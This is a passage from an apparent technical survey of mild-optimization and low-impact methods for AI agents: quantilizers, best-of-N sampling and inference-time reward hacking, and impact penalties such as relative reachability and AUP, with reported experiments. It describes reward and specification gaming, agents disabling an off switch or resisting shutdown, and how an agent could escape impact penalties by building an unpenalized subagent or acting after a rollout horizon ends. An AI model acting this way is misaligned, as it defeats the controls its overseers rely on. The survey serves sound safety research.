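An action that straddles the cutoff gets the leftover probability, and lower-ranked actions get none. Turner and Tadepalli give a version in which tied actions at the cutoff share the remainder in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q=1$, the agent samples from the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks toward 0, it becomes a maximizer, though only over actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

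Suppose 90% of people asked for 100 paperclips would choose WORKSHOP, 9.89% FACTORY, 0.1% GUARD and 0.01% PROBES. PROBES has the highest expected number of clips, followed by FACTORY, GUARD and WORKSHOP. The table shows how often a quantilizer would pick each plan.

| Plan | $q=1$ (base) | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.001$ | $q=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WORKSHOP | 90% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FACTORY | 9.89% | 19.78% | 98.9% | 90% | 0 |
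| GUARD | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| PROBES | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |

At $q=0.1$ the agent never chooses WORKSHOP, and each of the other plans becomes ten times as likely as it was. The agent chooses PROBES one time in a thousand, whereas a maximizer would always choose it. At $q=0.0001$ the agent always chooses PROBES too, so it is no safer than the maximizer.

The customer wanted WORKSHOP but will nearly always get a factory at $q=0.1$ because of the utility function. If the agent instead cares only about having at least 100 clips, GUARD ranks first and WORKSHOP second, so the same quantilizer picks WORKSHOP 99% of the time and GUARD, the maximizer's choice, 1% of the time. This fits Arbital's advice to combine a limited goal with mild optimization.

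### The factor of 1/q

Let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does and the utility function leaves out. Assume that it is never negative. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of an action by $1/q$ if it keeps the whole action, by less if the action straddles the cutoff, and by zero otherwise. So $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$ for every action, and

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

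According to MIRI's announcement of the paper, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, or why. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random pick is very likely to be fine, but an agent that optimized as hard as it could might choose only bad apples.

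Taylor also proved that no other rule does better if designers know only that hidden costs are never negative and average at most $k$ under the base distribution. If a rule makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base distribution does, all the hidden cost might lie in that action, and the rule's expected cost would then exceed $k/q$. A rule can therefore guarantee an expected cost of at most $k/q$ only if it keeps every action within the quantilizer's limit. Among the rules that do, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility because it gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probability runs out.

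The theorem's bound holds even in the worst case, whichever actions are harmful, so designers who know more about which ones are may be able to do better. If they know that PROBES is dangerous, they can forbid it.

### When hidden benefits cancel hidden costs

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens if the utility function leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose people choose each of two actions half the time. One has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other a hidden harm of 1,000, so the hidden effects average zero. If the utility function slightly favors the harmful action, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ will always choose it and lose 1,000. The example works equally well with any larger number, so the loss has no upper limit.

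Carey proved that if hidden benefits can't exceed some limit $c$, the quantilizer still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. Its true performance is at least its expected utility minus

$$\frac{k}{q}+\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

With $q=0.1$, that is $10k+9c$. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only an exact copy of the base distribution keeps any guarantee. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either pure imitation or pure optimization has the best guarantee.

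Ordinary actions may have large effects that nobody intends, some good and some bad. An agent that simply imitated people would preserve the balance between the two, but a quantilizer favors some of their actions over others, which could upset it. MIRI lists this problem among the known weaknesses of quantilizers.

Carey also ran experiments on three control tasks, giving each agent a flawed score to pursue. In the first, a car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, although the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. In the second, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although it was supposed to keep moving without falling. The third was a video pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick the designer wanted to rule out. Carey had between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people playing each game, and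 trained the quantilizers to imitate the recordings that earned the highest flawed scores.

Agents trained only to maximize the flawed score exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents in every task. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings, but in the other two the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's condition on hidden rewards. The theorem compares a quantilizer with the worst that could happen under a maximizer, so it doesn't imply that a quantilizer will beat imitation. Carey's trained agents only approximated true quantilizers.

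### Many choices

The bound applies to a single decision. If an agent with $q=0.1$ fills 100 separate orders for paperclips, the chance that it launches probes at least once is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{100}\approx 9.5\%$$

compared with about 1% for the base distribution. After 1,000 orders the quantilizer's chance is about 63%, and a single launch could be enough to start an expansion.

The expected harm still stays within ten times that of the base distribution if each order does its own separate harm. This is no longer true if the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose an agent writes a computer program one bit at a time, with equal base probabilities for 0 and 1, and uses $q=0.5$ for each bit. It can choose the bit it prefers every time, and so write any program it likes. A dangerous program of 1,000 bits would have a base probability of $2^{-1000}$, but the agent could write it with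 certainty by making each bit only twice as likely.

Designers can avoid this by having the agent quantilize over whole programs, so that no program becomes more than twice as likely. But the agent then does little better than the base distribution, because it can only choose at random from the better half of all programs. This change wouldn't help with the paperclip orders. An agent that quantilized over all 100 orders at once with $q=0.1$, ranking them by total clips, would launch probes in about 9.9% of cases.

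### Picking the best of several answers

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human writing as the base distribution. A user could ask it how a good and capable person would carry out a task, sample several answers and keep the best one. Developers commonly do something similar, called best-of-$N$ sampling. They draw $N$ answers from a model, score them with a reward model (a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer), and return the highest-scoring one.

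Best-of-$N$ can choose an answer only if it is among the $N$ samples, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times the answer's base probability. This is the same limit that a quantilizer with $q=1/N$ obeys. For the paperclip plans, the best of ten samples is PROBES 0.1% of the time, just as for the quantilizer. But it is FACTORY only 65% of the time and WORKSHOP 35%, because ten samples often contain nothing better than WORKSHOP. The quantilizer does better under the same limit, as Taylor's theorem implies.

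Drawing more samples can eventually make the answers worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value. The top-scoring answer out of thousands may be one whose reward-model score is far too high. Under the paper's assumptions, true quality can change direction at most once as the number of samples $N$ grows, and in the typical harmful case it rises to a peak and then falls. The paper gives a method for finding the peak, but it requires examples whose true quality is known.

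Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed this pattern on school mathematics problems. As $N$ grew, the reward model's scores kept rising, but after a point the answers became less accurate.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, looked for a method that wouldn't get worse with more samples and arrived at the quantilizer. They proved that, under one natural penalty for departing from the original model, the best policy is to pick at random from the top $1/M$ of the model's answers. This is a quantilizer with $q=1/M$. To approximate it with $M=10$, a developer can draw 1,000 answers and return a random one from the top 100. Drawing a million answers instead makes the approximation more accurate without making the developer rely more on the reward model.

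Up to a constant factor, their method falls short of a better policy by at most

$$\mathcal{E}_M+M\varepsilon+\frac{1}{N}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how often the reward model misjudges which of two typical answers is better. The first term, $\mathcal{E}_M$, measures how much of the better policy's behavior can't be matched because it is more than $M$ times as likely as under the original model. With a larger $M$, more of that behavior can be matched, but the reward model's errors have a larger effect.

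Sriraman and Block measure performance by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new answer to one from the original model. A catastrophic answer therefore counts as a single loss, no worse than a slightly dull one. Taylor's bound on expected cost also applies to their method, because the method makes no answer more than $M$ times as likely as it was under the original model. That bound is more informative about rare disasters than the win rate is.

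Another option is to change the scores and keep the selection rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that looks atypical, then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. A good but unusual answer could still win if its original score is high enough. The method relies on a detector that can recognize unfamiliar dangers as unfamiliar.

### How closely a proxy must track the real goal

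Taylor's theorem treats the utility function as right apart from some hidden costs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different assumption, that the score an agent pursues (the proxy) has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward when the base policy is acting. They proved that

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

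where $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\tilde R$ are the agent's gains over the base policy in true reward and in the proxy, and the two $\sigma$s are how much each reward varies under the base policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the agent departs from the base policy. To calculate it, one takes the number of times likelier the agent makes each thing it does, averages this over the agent's own behavior, and subtracts 1.

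For a quantilizer making one decision, $\chi^2$ is $1/q-1$. If the proxy follows a normal distribution, the top 10% of actions average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean. With $r=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, the formula guarantees a true gain of about 0.5 standard deviations. At $q=0.01$ the proxy gain rises to 2.67 standard deviations, but the formula now allows a true loss of about 1.9. To guarantee any gain, the correlation $r$ would have to be above 0.96 at $q=0.01$ and above 0.999 at $q=0.0001$, and few proxies for anything complicated are likely to be that good.

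This result allows hidden benefits as well as hidden costs, because the correlation limits the size of both relative to $\sigma_R$. But if the base policy occasionally causes a catastrophe, $\sigma_R$ may be enormous, and a loss equal to even a small fraction of it could be unacceptable.

Developers who train chatbots on human preferences already penalize departures from an earlier version of the model, usually measured by KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this penalizes very unusual behavior too little. Suppose the base policy does something once in a billion times and the trained agent does it once in a hundred. This adds only about 0.16 to the KL divergence, but 100,000 to the $\chi^2$ divergence. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ would be stricter still, doing it at most once in 100 million times.

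They also recommend comparing the situations each policy reaches, since small changes in behavior can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but let the patient's blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true reward in five tasks (higher is better).

| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | $\chi^2$ limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
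|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a limit, every agent did much worse than the base policy. In the traffic task, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could go faster. The $\chi^2$ limit prevented this kind of failure in all five tasks. But in the pandemic task, the agent remained far below what training on the true reward achieved, so staying close to a mediocre base policy can mean giving up a lot of true reward. The results use the best strength for each limit, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by checking the true reward. Designers who don't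 know it would have to estimate the right strength.

### What the base distribution already contains

All of these guarantees depend on the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. Nobody can write down the probability of everything a sensible person might do. A model trained on human behavior can estimate those probabilities, but a quantilizer can greatly magnify small errors in them. If a trusted person would never launch self-copying probes but the model gives that action a one-in-a-million chance, a quantilizer with $q$ equal to one in a million could launch them every time.

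*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) makes the same point about KL limits and proposes a cautious imitator that assigns low probability to anything the person it imitates might never do. An agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the real person. But the imitator may be unsure about almost everything, which would leave the agent with hardly anything it is allowed to do and force it to keep asking people for help.

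Even a perfect model of human behavior would include human disasters. In the paperclip example, PROBES has a footprint of $10^{30}$, so its 0.01% chance raises the average footprint of the base distribution to about $10^{26}$. A guarantee that the quantilizer's average footprint will be at most ten times that is useless. Without PROBES, the base distribution's average would be about 1,000, and most of that would come from GUARD.

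Testing can't easily rule out such rare actions. Suppose designers want to keep the chance of a disaster below one in a million over 100 decisions at $q=0.1$. The base probability of a disaster would have to be below about one in a billion per decision. To be 95% confident of that from samples alone, they would need to examine about three billion samples and find no disasters. They would also have to be able to recognize a disaster.

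*Quantilizers and Generative Models* adds that a language model can imitate more than just ordinary people. As the agent searches further into the model's unlikely answers, it may find the work of an exceptional biologist, but also that of a deceptive AI pretending to be one. The post concludes that quantilizing gives little advantage over the model itself, because whatever makes the agent more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since finding a one-in-1,000 answer requires around 1,000 samples.

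One reply to the post is that quantilizers were meant to be safer than agents that optimize without a human model, not to make the human model itself safer. This seems right when the task needs only a little more than typical human skill. For example, an agent asked for a paperclip design as good as the best 10% of human designs would use a $q$ of 0.1 and take on at most ten times the ordinary risk.

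The agent's restraint also comes entirely from the people it imitates. A quantilizer based on people who never leave their planet is unlikely to settle other galaxies. If launching probes became as common as building factories, a quantilizer based on the new behavior would launch them often, even with the same utility function and $q$.

### Tasks that no human has done

If nobody has done a task before, its solution will usually have a tiny base probability. Huang and colleagues show why this is a problem for any method that relies on samples and an imperfect reward model. Suppose the ideal answer has a base probability of one in 10,000, and the reward model's typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, every such method falls short of the ideal by at least 0.25 in its worst case.

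A quantilizer's outcome depends on how common safe solutions are compared with disastrous plans that rank at least as high. Suppose the base distribution would produce a safe solution once in a billion attempts and such a disaster once in 100 billion. With $q$ at about one in a billion, the agent would usually solve the problem and cause a disaster about 1% of the time. If disasters were as common as safe solutions, it would cause a disaster half the time. Safe solutions and disasters are both too rare for anyone to measure their frequency by watching people work.

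Designers could instead divide a new task into steps that people do every day, and use a moderate $q$ for each. The agent might then design a new kind of engine through thousands of ordinary calculations and tests. Each step would stay close to human behavior, but as with the program written one bit at a time, this wouldn't limit what the steps could produce together. People would still have to check the finished design before building it.

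## Can an agent be penalized for changing too much?

A quantilizer is restrained because it acts much as people do. An agent with an impact measure can choose any plan it likes, but it pays for changing the world. It maximizes

$$\text{task reward}-\lambda\times\text{deviation from a baseline}$$

The baseline is the state designers compare the world with, often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of deviation from the baseline.

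The penalty is meant to spare designers from listing everything the agent should leave alone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that could cross a room slightly faster by walking into a vase. A penalty for breaking things would outweigh the few seconds saved. A robot making an omelette would still break eggs, because the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

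### Setting the price

Suppose the agent gets a task reward of 1 for making at least 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise, and each plan's deviation is measured by its footprint. Doing nothing scores 0.

| Plan | No penalty | $\lambda=10^{-10}$ | $\lambda=0.001$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WORKSHOP | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.989 | −0.01 |
| FACTORY | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −99 |
| GUARD | 0.999 | 0.9989 | −999 | $-10^{6}$ |
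| PROBES | 0.5 | $-10^{20}$ | $-10^{27}$ | $-10^{30}$ |

The agent picks GUARD at $\lambda=10^{-10}$, picks WORKSHOP at $0.001$, and does nothing at $1$. It picks WORKSHOP whenever $\lambda$ is between about $9\times10^{-9}$ and $0.99$. That range is wide, but designers would have to know roughly where it lies.

The range also depends on how they measure the footprint. If they used its logarithm to base 10, the four footprints would be 0, 2, 6 and 30, and at $\lambda=0.001$ GUARD would score 0.993 and WORKSHOP 0.99. If they counted only the steel that goes into the clips, GUARD and WORKSHOP would have the same footprint, and GUARD would score higher at any $\lambda$ low enough for the agent to act at all.

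An agent that values every clip equally would never choose WORKSHOP, whatever the penalty weight $\lambda$. PROBES has an expected value of $5\times10^{39}$ clips and a footprint of $10^{30}$, so its value exceeds its penalty until $\lambda$ reaches $5\times10^{9}$. At that weight, WORKSHOP's penalty far exceeds its value, so the agent does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, therefore require a task reward with a ceiling that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty.

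A designer might start with a very high penalty and lower it step by step until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might do nothing for a million steps and then go straight to something dangerous at the next step. The agent that values every clip equally does this, switching from inaction to PROBES as $\lambda$ falls below $5\times10^{9}$.

### What counts as change

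Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ mean that the signal gets through. The designers choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of their values in world $w$, one possible penalty is

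$$R=\max_w\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\big|$$

An agent that took over the world would disturb many of these variables and would have trouble keeping them all at their usual values while it did so. Effects that nobody could predict don't count. If the agent serves a capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and this happens to swing a very close election, the agent still has a low impact, because many other small events could have done the same.

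However, this formula can give a low value for a large change. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely lists of values without the AI, and 1,000 completely different ones, also equally likely, with it. The AI has changed everything, but no list's probability has changed by more than 0.001, so $R$ is only 0.001. Adding the differences instead of taking the largest would give 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as one option among several, and the choice among them matters.

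Krakovna and colleagues measure change by what the agent can no longer do. They define the reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ as 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and something in between that shrinks with the number of steps it needs. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline state $s'_t$:

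$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

If the number of steps doesn't matter and each action has only one possible outcome, this penalty is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

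Relative reachability does distinguish them, though not always by much. Ten vases that can each be intact or broken have 1,024 possible arrangements. Breaking one vase puts half of these out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. The penalty therefore gives an agent that has already done a lot of damage little reason to stop.

### Penalizing power

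Relative reachability has a more basic limitation as a restraint on expansion, because it penalizes only losses. It does not penalize an agent for gaining the ability to reach new states, although it may penalize anything the agent destroys along the way.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalize gains as well. Their method, AUP, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it never pursues. For each auxiliary goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect on that goal if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then devoted itself to the goal. If $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

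$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the agent could score 10 on each after doing nothing. If seizing a power station would raise these scores to 14, 12 and 16, the changes add up to 12 and the penalty is $\lambda\times12/30$, or $0.4\lambda$.

This connects the penalty to instrumental convergence. If resources help with a wide range of goals, an agent that acquires them becomes better at many auxiliary goals at once, even if designers picked those goals at random. The penalty also resembles a limit on changes in POWER, a measure of an agent's average prospects across many reward functions.

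Turner and colleagues had another reason to penalize gains. If an agent will be switched off unless it resists, resisting leaves it better able to achieve nearly every goal than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone would let the agent resist without being penalized.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), derives a similar measure from the idea that people may want the agent to do something else later. The agent earns a bonus for still being able to reach each possible future goal. On its own, this would encourage it to gather power, and might lead it to take food away from a person who was about to eat it, in case a future task involved the food. To prevent this, the method imagines a second agent that starts from the baseline, and pays for goal $i$ only once both agents have reached it. The bonus for each goal is the average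 of

$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, and $N_i(s)$ and $N_i(s')$ are the numbers of steps the two agents need. If the real agent is three steps from the goal and the imaginary one is five, the bonus is $\gamma^5$, so the real agent gains nothing by being closer. It loses nothing either. When nothing is left to chance, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it removes a reason to acquire resources without adding a reason not to.

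### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. But the world changes on its own, and an agent penalized for those changes will try to prevent them. In the 2018 paper's sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt.

Comparing the actual world with one where the agent had never acted solves that problem but creates another. In a second example, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

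Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, after which the intact vase is part of the baseline. But the baseline also comes to include the delayed effects of the agent's earlier actions. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whether or not the agent does anything more, so the agent isn't penalized for the breakage. Designers can reduce this problem with rollouts, which use a model of the world to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. For probes bound for other galaxies, the rollouts would have to cover millions or billions of years.

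Rollouts still don't give the agent a reason to undo what it has started. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open a door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended going back to measuring change against the world where the agent never acted.

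That baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, just as it gives the agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Both actions undo an effect the agent caused, and only someone who knows the purpose of the task can tell which effect should last. In the 2018 experiments, agents left the rescued vase alone if the penalty ignored reversible changes, but such a penalty leaves every other reversible change unpenalized too.

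Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. If the agent's actions are compared with that crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. An agent in charge of a power grid or a fleet of spacecraft would be in a similar position.

### Handing the work to a subagent

An agent may be able to escape the penalty by building a subagent that has none. Suppose an AUP agent builds a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and the agent then does nothing forever. If the penalty compares each action with doing nothing, the agent's penalty is zero from then on, even while the machine launches the probes. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a 2020 post, describes ways subagents can undermine penalties like AUP.

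The agent is still penalized for the step in which it builds the machine. But AUP penalizes only changes in what the agent itself could achieve, and a powerful machine can keep those changes small. As *Appendix*, a related post, explains, the machine might commit to taking certain actions if the agent ever asked for them. The commitment affects the penalty even though the agent never asks, because it could ask.

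This trick works less well against a rule that requires the agent to keep an ability, because the machine has to leave the agent that ability. If a rule instead forbids the agent to gain an ability, the machine can have the ability in the agent's place. A limit on acquiring resources is a rule of this second kind, so it is especially easy to evade.

Defenders of impact measures reply that rollouts would include the machine's future actions, so the agent would be penalized for them at the start. But the rollouts in the 2019 experiments ended after nine steps, and a machine could wait until the tenth to act. Even a long rollout would miss some of the machine's effects if it tracked only the first agent's abilities.

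Armstrong and Levinstein's variables describe the world rather than the agent, so probes count as a change no matter who launches them. Their baseline is always the world in which the AI was never turned on. Together, these choices close the loophole as long as the agent's predictions include the subagent's behavior, but they bring back the incentive to undo useful results.

### Vases, crates and living cells

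Researchers first tested these measures in grid worlds, where an agent moves between the squares of a small board. In the 2018 experiments, the penalty based only on returning to the baseline failed in a world where the agent had to push a box aside. Moving the box in either direction was irreversible, so the agent took the shorter route and jammed it in a corner. Agents penalized using relative reachability or AUP avoided this. When the baseline was doing nothing at each step, they also left the sushi and the rescued vase alone. But Krakovna and colleagues chose the size of each penalty by checking which size gave the best true performance, a score that designers of a real system would not have.

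Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five worlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and $\lambda=0.67$. In each world, the agent could cause one side effect that its task reward ignored. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome. Every agent except the one without a penalty had a perfect model of the world.

| Agent | Jamming a crate | Hitting a person | Disabling the off switch | Putting a vase back | Blocking a pallet |
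|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Five random goals were enough to protect the crate, which supports the idea that the same kinds of damage interfere with most goals. But a version of AUP that learned without a model disabled the off switch. It compared each action with doing nothing for only one step, after which it could still have disabled the switch. Disabling the switch right away therefore brought a penalty of 1 unit before scaling, when the full difference between staying on and shutting down was 250. The same comparison would give an agent only a small penalty for launching probes today if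 it could still launch them tomorrow.

The size of the penalty mattered here too. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer do anything else and incurred a penalty of exactly $\lambda$. Since reaching the goal also earned a reward of 1, the agent never did so if $\lambda$ was above 1.

Larger worlds made the calculations harder. In the 2020 experiments on future tasks, agents collected coins from behind boxes. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. A neural network that approximated it reduced side effects to an average of 1.04 per episode, compared with three for an agent without a penalty.

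*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a more complicated test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. An agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, and its side effects are the damage it does to green patterns that don't affect its score. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new living cells at random. Agents penalized for every change from the starting state did poorly in these levels and tended to destroy the spawners to prevent new cells from appearing. With large penalties, agents did almost nothing.

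*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, using a single auxiliary goal that a neural network had derived from random exploration. The paper compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 28% | higher |
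| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

One auxiliary goal prevented an impressive amount of damage, even though it contained no information about which cells mattered. However, the researchers tested the agents on the same levels used to train them. In two of the tasks, penalizing every change from the start prevented more damage than AUP did, but the agent received less reward. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, and the researchers could not explain why. Raising the final $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made it stop moving entirely.

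These tests mostly measure whether an agent avoids careless damage, such as trampling green cells. An agent that passes them has not turned down a chance to gain a lot of power, because none of the tests offers one, though the off switch comes closest.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language models. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models that score each possible action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a cautious default action. Their method also adjusts $\lambda$ as the agent works:

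$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm done by the last action, $\alpha$ is the average harm people are willing to accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, an action with a harm of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.095, and 19 harmless actions bring it back down. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run average harm can't exceed $\alpha$ if the default action is harmless and the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from the default.

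They tested the method on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the options by how well they served the game's objectives, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for qualities like honesty and fairness. The table shows averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps each.

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
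|---|---|---|
| Always the most cautious option | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The method offers a way to choose $\lambda$, but it has to learn from mistakes. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which would include a launch of self-copying probes. The method also relied on a way of detecting harm from the start, because the default in these games was the option with the fewest ethical violations.

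Other recent work penalizes particular harms directly. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favors for one another that may harm a team that isn't present. With a penalty for such harm, the share of risky favors that caused it fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of all favors that the agents did also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. *RLVP* (2026) reports that penalizing agents during training for breaking rules, such as the rule to read something before changing it, cut harmful actions to about a sixth on one benchmark. Task success stayed about the same, although the small model tested rarely succeeded anyway.

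Developers can also restrict an agent from outside. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a protocol that lets developers label software tools as read-only or destructive, and a system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. These safeguards are practical for agents that use a known set of tools, but they depend on people to say in advance what is harmful or irreversible, which general impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

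### When every action has wide effects

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviewed the proposals and found that low impact was still hard to define formally. At a large scale the difficulty is partly physical, because an agent rearranges particles throughout its future even if it stays inactive. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude effects that the agent can't predict, but a more capable agent can predict more effects, so this rule excludes fewer of them. Even the news that an AI had done something might influence economic policy or the development of later AI systems. In that case, there may be no penalty that allows the agent to do something useful but prevents it from doing anything dangerous.

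AUP could instead be too weak. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary rewards at random from between 0 and 1. For the agent with a million possible end states at home and a billion if it expands, expansion improves its prospects on such a goal by only about one part in a million. The penalty for taking over other solar systems would then be about a millionth of $\lambda$. Auxiliary goals that always benefit from more matter and energy would make the penalty larger, but designers would have to choose them deliberately.

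Some tasks also require a large impact. A single low-impact AI would not help people deflect an asteroid, because saving the Earth changes a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest asking two AIs where to aim a laser, with each giving one coordinate. Each AI cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate changes almost nothing. The arrangement fails if the AIs can see that both are on.

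The reverse can happen by accident, when many AIs that each have a low impact together have a high one. A million agents could each take a millionth of a planet. Armstrong and Levinstein think designers could fix this by making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but they call this a patch. Designers who keep patching a penalty will stop when they can no longer think of a way around it, and a more capable agent may still find one.

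## Would a restrained agent stay restrained?

An agent that can rewrite its own code can delete an impact penalty instead of finding a way around it. A satisficer could also delete its target, and a quantilizer its random choice. An agent is reflectively stable if it would choose to keep its present way of deciding when able to rewrite itself. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) applies the term to individual properties of an AI system, so an agent could be stable in what it wants but not in how hard it tries to get it.

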